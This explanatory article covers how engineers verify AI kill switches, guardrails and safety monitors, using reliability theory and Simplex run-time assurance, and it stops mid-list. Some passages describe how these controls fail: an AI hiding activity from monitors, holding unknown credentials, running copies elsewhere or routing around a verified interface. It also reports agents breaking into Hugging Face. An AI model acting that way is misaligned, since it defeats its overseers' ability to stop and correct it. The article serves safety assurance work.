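# Testing AI kill switches, fail-safes and guardrails, and what it adds to verification

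## What AI safety mechanisms are and what it means to verify them

An AI safety mechanism is any part engineers add to an AI system to stop, restrain or correct it. The common kinds are kill switches, fail-safes, guardrails and safety monitors. Each acts on the controlled system, meaning the AI model or machine together with its tools and surroundings. Verifying a mechanism means showing, by testing, proof or argument, that it does what people rely on it to do.

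These parts are needed because machine learning is hard to verify by the usual methods. Engineers ordinarily check a critical system against a specification and then change it as little as possible. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that a neural network has no explicit design derived from a specification, and that its developers retrain it often without leaving a record of changes useful to a verifier. A small, fixed component beside the network looks much easier to check, but engineers disagree about whether they can check it by itself. In separate testing, they test the mechanism and the system it will control apart, then combine the results by argument. In joint testing, they test the mechanism while it runs with that system.

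### Four kinds of mechanism

A kill switch halts all or part of a system on command. Emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants are examples. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a kill switch for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks through tools such as browsers and databases. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs, so it works largely by cutting off the agent's access to other systems.

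A fail-safe is a design that brings a system to a safe state without a command when something fails. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes the classic example from nuclear engineering, a control rod that drops into the reactor by gravity when active control fails. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed something comparable for AI, a chip that runs only with a valid operating license, so that a missing authorization stops the hardware. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them.

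A guardrail is a narrower mechanism: a filter, classifier or rule that blocks certain inputs, outputs or actions while the rest of the system keeps running. Moon and Varshney verified one inside PocketFlow, a minimalist framework for building agents. The model can only request actions from a fixed list of types. The software layer around it checks each request against a policy, and a request that breaks the policy has no effect on the outside world. They call this layer a fail-safe, but it works as a guardrail because it checks every action instead of waiting for a breakdown.

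A safety monitor is a separate component that watches the controlled system and intervenes when it detects a hazard. OpenAI runs one on its own agents, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its layers: probes that read the model's internal activations, a second model that reviews behavior, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. According to The Next Web (2026), alerts page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI overhauled this process after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

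Developers usually combine these kinds of mechanisms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside the training of the model. The pause at the end of OpenAI's monitoring chain is a kill switch that a person operates using the monitor's evidence. Engineers therefore learn little about the pause from a good result for the probes.

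Mechanisms also differ in how much they need the AI's cooperation, from a licensed chip, which needs none, to a typed instruction to stop, which needs a great deal. A test of a mechanism that needs cooperation is partly a test of the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the controllability of AI, argues that a refusal is not enough and that an interruption has to halt execution and keep the AI from continuing through other reasoning paths, tool calls or delegation. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), by contrast, proposes an AI whose own objective leads it to shut itself down, but leaves open whether the AI would follow the objective that far.

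Monitors can also depend on cooperation, though less obviously. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and Moon and Varshney cite studies in which the reasoning did not.

### Several switches with different owners

Most AI systems in service have several kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), November 2026) sorts them by intervention level, from the hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more owners with technical control of the switch, and the owner need not be the AI's developer. Each level offers both narrow and broad actions. At the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center,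 and at the network level, an owner can block one IP address or cut the connections between many.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options in the United States as a six-rung ladder, with the least precise and costliest option last.

| Action | Who can take it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and detect | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
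| Disconnect voluntarily, revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that its operators never learned of |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on other firms' machines |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach them |
| Compel disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, firms that rent out data center space | One missed path keeps the system online |
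| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Backup power is a practical worry because it kept data centers running in two recent events in which they lost their grid connection, according to Colgan and colleagues. Legislators have also begun to treat stopping an AI system as several abilities. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House, separately lists stopping a model's operations, ending user access and suspending accounts, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

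Governments can also order AI models shut off, and such an order can affect more people than it targets. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality at scale, so in practice the order became a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The European Commission has had the power since August 2 to require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model from the EU market, The Next Web reported.

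### Demands, coverage and false activations

Engineers use a few basic terms to describe how well a mechanism works. A demand is an occasion when the mechanism should act. Coverage is the share of demands on which it acts and prevents the harm. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand, which equals one minus the coverage for the same population of demands. A false activation occurs when the mechanism acts although nothing is wrong.

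Suppose engineers watch 1,000 runs of an agent with a mechanism attached. In 100 runs the agent does something the mechanism should stop, and the other 900 are harmless.

| | Mechanism halts the run | Mechanism lets it continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 20 | 880 | 900 |

If all 90 halts came in time to prevent the harm, coverage is 90 percent and the estimated probability of failure on demand is 10 percent. The mechanism also halted 20 of 900 harmless runs, or about 2 percent, so 20 of its 110 halts (18 percent) were false. In real use, demands may be far rarer than one run in ten, which would raise the share of false halts. With 100 demands among 100,000 runs, the same rates would produce about 2,200 false halts and 90 justified ones. Staff who answer that many false alarms may well start to ignore them.

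Terrosi and colleagues use the same four outcomes for a self-driving car with a safety monitor: mitigation, accident, false alert and safe. In their account, an accident can happen because the monitor misses the obstacle, or it can happen even though the monitor detects the obstacle and acts. A mechanism's coverage can therefore be lower than its detection rate.

Coverage also depends on which demands the testers choose. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, Axios reported. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20, so it caught the other 12 in some trials and missed them in others. Average coverage over the 40 was therefore between 23 and 47 percent. Coverage would be 100 percent if an attacker used only the 8 and zero if the attacker used only the 20.

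### What a test can establish

A test of a safety mechanism can address three questions:

- Does the mechanism do what its specification says?
- Does it stop this particular system?
- Does stopping leave the world safe?

A safety mechanism can meet its specification and still fail to prevent harm. For example, OpenAI has a rule that responders pause an activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff could rehearse this procedure and keep to the limit every time, which would meet the specification, but an agent that needed ten minutes to copy out a database would finish before the pause.

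Much of the testing in the research literature concerns the specification. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for the vision systems of cars, drones and robots. Researchers often test the detecting part of a monitor separately from the vehicle. They add noise, unfamiliar objects or deliberate attacks to sets of images, then count the errors the monitor misses and the valid images it rejects. These counts do not directly measure accidents prevented, because missing a pedestrian can kill someone, while mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change the car's behavior at all. The survey also cites work by Haq and others in which tests on stored data gave more favorable results than tests in a running simulation, which revealed several additional safety violations.

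Engineers can learn whether a mechanism stops a particular system by comparing that system with and without it. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers three measures for this. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with its monitor than without it. Residual hazard compares the monitored system with an ideal one that makes no errors, and availability cost measures the useful operation lost to the monitor's interventions. If safety is scored from 0 to 1, safety gain ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the monitor has made the system more dangerous.

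The comparison should also include the people who operate a mechanism. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. For a kill switch, its list of failures includes a command that never comes and one that lasts for the wrong length of time, either of which would make even a flawless switch fail.

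Whether stopping an AI system is safe depends on what it is doing at the time. Emergency braking is a standard response for a self-driving car, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that it may be unsafe on a highway, and that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching off an AI works if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These conditions often hold for a model on known infrastructure. They may not hold when the AI supports essential services, or when other people and systems have already acted on its output.

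### The case for separate testing and the case for joint testing

The case for separate testing begins with simplicity. Terrosi and colleagues, who reject the argument, give a clear account of it. A safety monitor is ideally much simpler than the controller that drives the car, so engineers can verify it once and have strong confidence in it. They estimate its coverage in extensive simulation, and separately estimate how often the controller gets into hazardous situations. The accident rate follows by multiplication:

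accident rate = rate of hazardous situations × (1 − coverage)

If the controller gets into a hazardous situation once in 10,000 kilometers and the monitor's coverage is 99 percent, engineers can expect one accident per million kilometers. Estimating the two factors takes far less testing than measuring such a rare event directly. When developers retrain the controller, they need only a new estimate of how often it causes hazards.

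Moon and Varshney have a stronger version that needs no estimate of coverage. They treat the AI as an unknown that may request any action of the permitted types, and prove that the layer around it enforces the policy for every such request. Because the proof assumes nothing about the model's training, capability or intentions, it still holds when the model is replaced. Similarly, a pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise.

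Terrosi and colleagues call the multiplication argument illusory. They argue that coverage depends on the controller as well as the monitor, because the controller determines which kinds of hazard the monitor has to handle. As the controller improves, it gets into fewer hazardous situations, but a larger share of those that remain may be kinds the monitor handles badly, which would lower coverage. In theory, coverage could fall so far that the car becomes less safe even though the controller alone has become safer. Every change to the controller invalidates the old coverage figure, so engineers have to test the whole vehicle again.

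This objection does not apply to a proof that covers every permitted action, so advocates of joint testing have to challenge the proof's premise. Moon and Varshney assume that every external effect of the agent passes through the interface they verified, and their guarantee excludes bugs in the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware. Whether a real agent can bypass the interface depends on the assembled system, and a more capable model may find a route that a weaker one missed. Defenders of separate testing can answer that these routes are in the software around the model, so engineers can audit them without running the model and need to repeat the audit only when that software changes. Advocates of joint testing doubt that any audit will find every route.

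## What probability theory says about testing the mechanism and the system separately

If the multiplication argument holds, far less testing is needed. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that an AI-controlled machine has fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. Because the accident rate is the hazard rate times (1 − coverage), the machine meets the target if it enters a hazardous situation less than once in 1,000 hours and its safety mechanism has coverage above 99 percent.

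### How many failure-free tests a claim requires

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a risk of error, α, that they are willing to accept. Once (1 − p)ⁿ is as small as α, a run without failures lets them claim a failure probability below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives:

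n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Counting each hour of operation as one trial, the formula gives these figures:

| Claim | p | α | Failure-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident rate below 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.00001 | 0.05 | about 300,000 hours |
| Hazard rate below 1 in 1,000 hours | 0.001 | 0.025 | about 3,700 hours |
| Coverage above 99 percent | 0.01 | 0.025 | about 370 demands |

Each partial claim needs 97.5 percent confidence because the two risks of error add up to the 5 percent that the regulator accepts. Separate testing then takes about one-eightieth of the hours. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives figures that follow from the same formula. To be 99 percent confident that a protection system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, testers must see about 4,600 demands without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, they must see about 46,000.

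A machine that runs for 3,700 hours without a hazard makes no demands on its safety mechanism, so the 370 demands in the last row of the table must come from elsewhere. If the machine met a hazard once in 1,000 hours, it would need about 370,000 hours to produce 370 demands by itself, longer than the direct test of the accident rate. Testing the mechanism and the system separately therefore saves time only if engineers stage the demands, for example in a simulator.

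### Why staged demands may mislead

Staged demands support a claim about real use only if they match, in kind and proportion, the demands that this particular machine produces. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, examined this for a main program and a checker that raises an alarm when the program's output is wrong. A different program gives the same checker different outputs to check, so they conclude that nobody can define the checker's coverage without assuming a particular program or population of programs. A new program could in principle move the coverage anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, though they think the extremes unlikely.

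In an invented example, a monitor stops 99.9 percent of ordinary hazards but only half of the unusual ones, and developers then retrain the monitored machine.

| Per 100,000 hours | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hazards | 99 | 15 |
| Unusual hazards | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 99.4% | 87.4% |
| Accidents | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The retrained machine gets into a fifth as many hazards but has about four times as many accidents, even though its monitor is unchanged. Terrosi and colleagues observed in a driving simulation that training a controller can make its monitor less effective.

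Accidents rose in the example because the number of unusual hazards rose. If retraining removed hazards and added none, coverage might still fall, but accidents could not increase. Popov and Strigini likewise say that an ordinary bug fix is sure to help only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. Developers can seldom promise that a change to a neural network will meet this condition.

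How far engineers can trust staged demands also depends on what causes the real ones. They can test how a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same mix. Faults then arrive faster, but there is no reason to expect the share that escapes the checker to change. Design faults are much harder to imitate. The faults that experimenters insert may have nothing in common with developers' real mistakes, so Popov and Strigini warn that coverage measured on inserted faults may be unrelated to coverage of real ones. Hazards created by an AI model's own behavior are probably more like design faults than like faults caused by cosmic rays.

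Littlewood and colleagues recommend the cautious course of treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last change. Engineers who apply this rule to an AI model have to restart the 3,700 hours each time they retrain it. If coverage depends on the model, they also have to restart the 370 demands.

### Why the failure probabilities of two channels do not multiply

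Reliability researchers met the same problem decades ago in systems with two channels, where a channel is a component that can bring the system to a safe state on its own. Such a system fails on a demand only if both channels fail. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the pair fails on 1 in a million only if the failures are independent, and they usually are not.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) uses an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps to explain why failures may not be independent. If one pump has failed to start, the conditions are probably hard on all pumps of that type, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. Similarly, some software inputs are harder than others for every programmer to handle. A landing in severe wind shear, for example, is harder to program for than level flight in good weather, so two teams working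 separately may both get it wrong.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee put this idea into mathematics in 1985. They defined the difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), as the probability that a program written for the task fails on x. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the model to channels that developers build by different methods, so that each channel has its own difficulty function. The probability that both channels fail on a random demand is then:

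P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pfdA and pfdB are the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand. The last term is the covariance of θA and θB, which is the average of their product over all demands minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the same demands tend to be difficult for both channels.

In a hypothetical case, 10 percent of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on 1 percent of those and never on the others.

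- Each channel fails on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of all demands, or 1 in 1,000.
- Both fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of all demands, or 1 in 100,000.
- Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives 0.000001, or 1 in a million.
- The covariance is the difference, 0.000009.

The two channels fail together ten times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict, even though they fail independently on any given demand. If channel A fails, the demand must have been difficult, so the chance that channel B also fails rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

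The same numbers can describe an AI system and its monitor. Suppose the AI creates a hazard in 1 percent of difficult situations and in no easy ones, and the monitor misses 1 percent of hazards in difficult situations and none in easy ones. Testers who stage hazards evenly across all situations will find that the monitor catches 99.9 percent of them. But the AI's own hazards all occur in difficult situations, where the monitor catches 99 percent, so the true accident rate is ten times what the testers calculate. Popov and Strigini also derive a covariance term for this arrangement. They point out that its sign is unknown, so leaving it out does not even give a safe upper limit on the accident rate. In their view, engineers have argued for years about redundant versions of software while accepting checkers as obviously good practice, although both are equally difficult to assess.

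Experiments confirm that failures cluster. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took the majority answer of three versions were still, on average, ten times as reliable as single versions. But some of these three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average gives little assurance about any particular system.

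Covariance can also be negative, and the two channels then fail together less often than independent channels would. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory if developers force the channels to differ, so that demands that are difficult for one are easy for the other. A designer who puts a simple mechanical cut-off beside a complex computer hopes for something like this. Engineers involved in licensing one two-channel protection system, which had to fail on at most one demand in a million, expected to analyze such design choices at length. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* suggests that the analysis might make it reasonable to call the dependence modest. But measuring the covariance directly would require many separately developed programs for the same task, and almost no project has them.

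Littlewood, Popov and Strigini therefore recommend testing the two-channel system as a whole in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000), and show how to learn more from that test. In their example, testers know that the channels fail on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 demands, but not how often both fail together. In 10,000 demands, one channel fails ten times and the other five times, but never both on the same demand. If the testers record only whether the system failed, they can be 95 percent sure that it fails on fewer than 2.9 demands in 10,000. If they also record each channel's failures, the figure drops to 1.8 in 10,000, because 15 failures without an overlap are evidence that the channels have different weaknesses. The gain is modest, and it disappears under one mathematically convenient choice of starting assumptions.

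### Sizewell B and the "possibly perfect" channel

A way around the covariance came from the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the primary system's software to operate until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

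The two systems together had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. The primary system's original target was 1 in 10,000, but the inspectorate accepted 1 in 1,000 after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable. The assessors claimed 1 in 10,000 for the secondary system, and the product of the two claims is 1 in 10 million. They knew they could not assume that the systems would fail independently, but they thought 1 in 10,000 was pessimistic enough for such simple equipment to make up for any dependence. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, objects that the reliability of one channel and the dependence between two are different things. Without some idea of how large the dependence is, nobody can say that a cautious reliability figure is enough to offset it.

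Littlewood proposed asking how likely it is that the secondary system is perfect, meaning that it has no design fault that could ever make it fail on a demand. Perfection can be easier to support than high reliability, though it sounds like a bolder claim. Engineers can argue from a simple design, and perhaps a proof, that a device has no faults. Someone who claims that a complex device fails once in a billion hours accepts that it has faults, and would need more testing than is practicable to show that they cause failures so rarely.

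Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, turned the idea into a theorem. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

1. The system is safe if A works, and it is safe if B is perfect. It can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
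2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike. Learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities multiply.

The result is:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 10,000, the bound is again 1 in 10 million, this time without assuming that the channels fail independently. Difficult demands no longer matter because the pessimistic second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

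However, pB is hard to estimate. It is the share of imperfect products among all the products that the same development process might have produced. No test measures that share directly, because a test can only show that a particular product is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that if B fails once during its final assessment, the claim that it is perfect no longer holds and engineers must replace the whole channel. They consider values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple software with strong verification.

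Assessors' uncertainty about pA and pB can also reintroduce dependence. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the safety requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby represent such shared doubts with a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists. The bound becomes approximately C + pA × pB. With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is 2 in 100,000. Reducing pB a hundredfold would only lower it to about 1 in 100,000, because C is unchanged. UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming nothing lower than 1 in 100,000 for common causes, so better proofs of B soon do little to lower the bound.

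Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a different method that doesn't need C. Its motto is "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 percent confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 percent confident that pB is too, the assessor can be 85 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The separate tests of hazard rate and coverage each needed 97.5 percent confidence because their doubts also add.

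### Monitored systems and false activations

Sizewell B has two systems that wait for an emergency. Most AI systems with a safety monitor are different, because one part does all the work and the monitor only watches it. Littlewood and Rushby adapted their result to this arrangement, which aircraft designers use:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F × P₁

F is the rate at which the controlled system violates a safety requirement, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such violations. M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. Apart from M₁, this is the product formula with the probability of imperfection in place of (1 − coverage). That substitution makes separate testing workable, because coverage depends on the kinds of hazard the controlled system creates, while a perfect monitor catches all of them. Developers can therefore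 replace the controlled system and estimate F again while keeping P₁, as long as the safety requirement and the monitor's connections stay the same.

False activations need their own estimate. The monitor is rarely needed, but it can raise a false alarm at any moment of normal operation, so the reliability of the working part does not reduce this risk. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the rate of false activations from the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect and the rate of false alarms if it is. A 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection already brings a large benefit when the concern is missed hazards, but they suggest that the chance may have to be as low as 1 in a million where a false activation would be dangerous. If testing shows that false alarms would be infrequent even with an imperfect monitor, this requirement can be relaxed to about 1 in 1,000.

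Two airliner incidents show what engineers must establish with evidence beyond these formulas. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection, which it reset. The roll rates were real, and the monitor had followed its specification exactly. It was perfect in the theorem's sense, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect. Littlewood and Rushby argue that how well a sign matches the real event varies from one demand to another, so it is a question of reliability that the claim of perfection does not cover. For an AI monitor, engineers may be able to verify the checking code separately, but they still have to find out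 how well the checked condition tracks harm in the actual system.

In the other case, parts depend on each other. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two fuel control computers was giving correct pumping commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system relayed its alarm only if both fuel control computers had failed. Designers had probably added this condition to prevent false alarms, but it made the monitor's alarm depend on the equipment the monitor was supposed to back up. M₁ has to account for this kind of dependence.

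### When perfection is too strong a claim

Testing does little to support a claim of perfection. A channel that passes a very long test may be perfect, or it may have a fault so rare that the test never triggered it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) recall their earlier result that if an assessor starts with only limited beliefs about the channel, then in the worst case even an endless series of successful tests does not increase confidence that it is perfect.

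They therefore settle for a channel that is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its probability of failure on demand is at most some very small number ε. With pB now standing for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's theorem. For a reactor that makes about two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99 percent chance of no failure in the reactor's lifetime. That may be good enough in practice, but it limits the reliability anyone can claim. With this ε and the Sizewell figures for pA and pB, the bound would be about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times weaker than the target. Meeting the target would require an ε below 1 in 10 million. By the formula for n, it would take about 30 million failure-free demands to show that at 95 percent confidence by testing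 alone.

Unlike perfection, quasi-perfection becomes more credible with successful tests, though slowly at first. In an illustrative calculation by Zhao and colleagues, with ε set at 1 in a million, the upper limit on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect started at 78 percent. It was still 74 percent after 100,000 failure-free demands, and about 0.01 percent after 10 million. When the assessor was initially much more confident that B was perfect, the limit started at 10 percent and fell to 2.5 percent after 100,000 demands. A good argument from the design can therefore lower the limit as much as a great deal of testing would.

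### Which AI safety mechanisms qualify

A simple hard-wired cut-off is the best candidate for the Littlewood and Rushby bound. A relay that disconnects a robot's motors when an arm passes a fixed limit has few parts and no learned behaviour, so engineers can examine its whole design. They can then make a case that it has no design faults, and that case still holds when the robot's AI changes. The relay can still wear out, which the theorem does not cover, but periodic proof tests address that risk.

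The claim has to cover everything between the hazard and the safe state. If a trained monitor decides when the relay opens, the monitor is part of the channel, and the relay's simplicity no longer helps much. The same is true if a person has to notice the danger and press a button. Cutting the power must also be enough to prevent the harm, which it is for a robot arm but not for an AI agent with copies running on other companies' computers.

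A guardrail that is itself a trained classifier does not qualify, because its developers measure its error rate and so generally know that it makes mistakes. The probability that it is imperfect is therefore 1, and the bound becomes pA × 1, the same as for the AI system with no guardrail. Quasi-perfection does not help either, because a classifier that misses 1 harmful request in 100 has a failure rate far above any useful ε. The guardrail may well stop 99 percent of harmful requests, but engineers can take credit for that figure only if they measured it on the actual system's requests and outputs. The guardrail's failures may also have a positive covariance with the model's, because if both learned from similar text, an unusual language or format may confuse both.

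The two kinds of mechanism also differ when an attacker is looking for weaknesses. A coverage figure from random demands is weak evidence of how a mechanism will perform when an attacker picks the demands. The bound for a possibly perfect channel already treats the channel as useless if it has any fault, so an attacker who finds a fault cannot make the channel worse than the bound assumes. An attacker can still make the controlled system fail more often, which raises pA. In the extreme case, pA is 1 and the bound is pB.

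The rule-based layer that Moon and Varshney verified is an intermediate case between the relay and the classifier, because it is software but does not learn. Assessors could reasonably treat it as possibly perfect, and pB would then cover the chance of an error in the proof or a gap in the policy. They would need a separate estimate for routes around the layer.

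## Formal proofs and run-time assurance

Control engineers have the strongest case for separate testing, because they can often prove that a small mechanism will keep a machine safe whatever its main controller does. They call this run-time assurance. One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US F-16 fighter. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The system does not depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it would have worked the same way if a neural network had been flying.

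### How the Simplex architecture works

A common design for run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- The primary controller does the normal work. It may be a person, a neural network or any other controller that nobody has fully verified.
- The backup controller is simpler and can bring the machine to a safe state.
- The monitor checks whether the backup could still do so.
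- The switch decides whose commands reach the actuators, such as motors and brakes.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for unmanned aircraft, applies the Simplex design to controllers that engineers cannot certify in the usual way. It puts the burden of verification on the other three parts. Hobbs and colleagues say that proving safety then gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller.

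The proof uses two sets of states, where a state is a list of quantities such as position and speed. The allowed set contains every state in which no harm has happened yet. The safe set contains only those allowed states from which the backup can keep the machine in the allowed set from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the allowed set but not in the safe set. Engineers must prove that a machine in the safe set never leaves it while the backup is in control.

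The switch then follows a fixed rule:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.

Any command that passes step 3 keeps the machine in the safe set, and so does the backup, so a machine that starts in the set stays in it. The proof does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if that controller is badly trained.

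Engineers often cannot work out the whole safe set of a complicated machine in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver during operation and check that it ends in a known safe state. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that with such checks, even the backup can be an unverified neural network. If the backup proposes an unsafe path, the monitor rejects it and the machine follows the last path that passed, so only the checking and switching need full proof.

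### An example with braking distance

Suppose a delivery vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). Its backup only brakes, slowing the vehicle by at least 5 meters per second every second. The braking distance is 40 meters, but the monitor has to act earlier because of three delays. Its distance reading may be 0.1 seconds old, the next check is 0.1 seconds away, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full force. If the monitor doesn't trigger the backup at one check, up to 0.5 seconds can pass between that check's distance reading and full braking. Meanwhile, the primary controller may be accelerating toward the wall.

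With v for speed, t for the total delay, a for the highest possible acceleration and b for the weakest possible braking, the vehicle needs this distance:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance covered before the brakes take hold, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed reached by then. If the vehicle can accelerate by at most 2 meters per second every second, d is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1, or about 54 meters. If a check at this speed finds the wall closer than that, the monitor must start braking.

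| Change to the vehicle or road | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 54 m |
| Stronger motor doubles the acceleration | 59 m |
| Slower sensing raises the delay to 0.8 seconds | 63 m |
| Wet road reduces braking from 5 to 4 m/s² | 65 m |

Developers can replace the driving AI without changing any of these distances, as long as the new model does not slow the monitor, for example by taking up time on a shared processor. But if they install the stronger motor without updating the monitor's formula, the vehicle could hit the wall at almost 7 meters per second.

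The proof also limits performance, because the vehicle brakes at 54 meters even if its AI would have stopped safely by itself. Engineers can reduce this loss by calculating a less cautious safe set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a mobile robot, which calculates its safe set for the current context and switches between several backups, so the unverified controller is less restricted.

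### What the proof assumes

A Simplex proof depends on four assumptions about the controlled system.

A monitor can do harm if its sensor readings are wrong. If an F-16's inertial navigation failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore required the system not to act when a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

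The machine must not be able to move from a safe state to an unrecoverable one between two checks. A vehicle's maximum acceleration limits how quickly its state can change. An AI agent that can send thousands of requests per second may have no comparable limit unless engineers impose one.

The switch must control every command that reaches the actuators. In a vehicle, engineers can check this by tracing the wiring, but an agent may have a second set of credentials or access to another computer that would let it bypass the switch.

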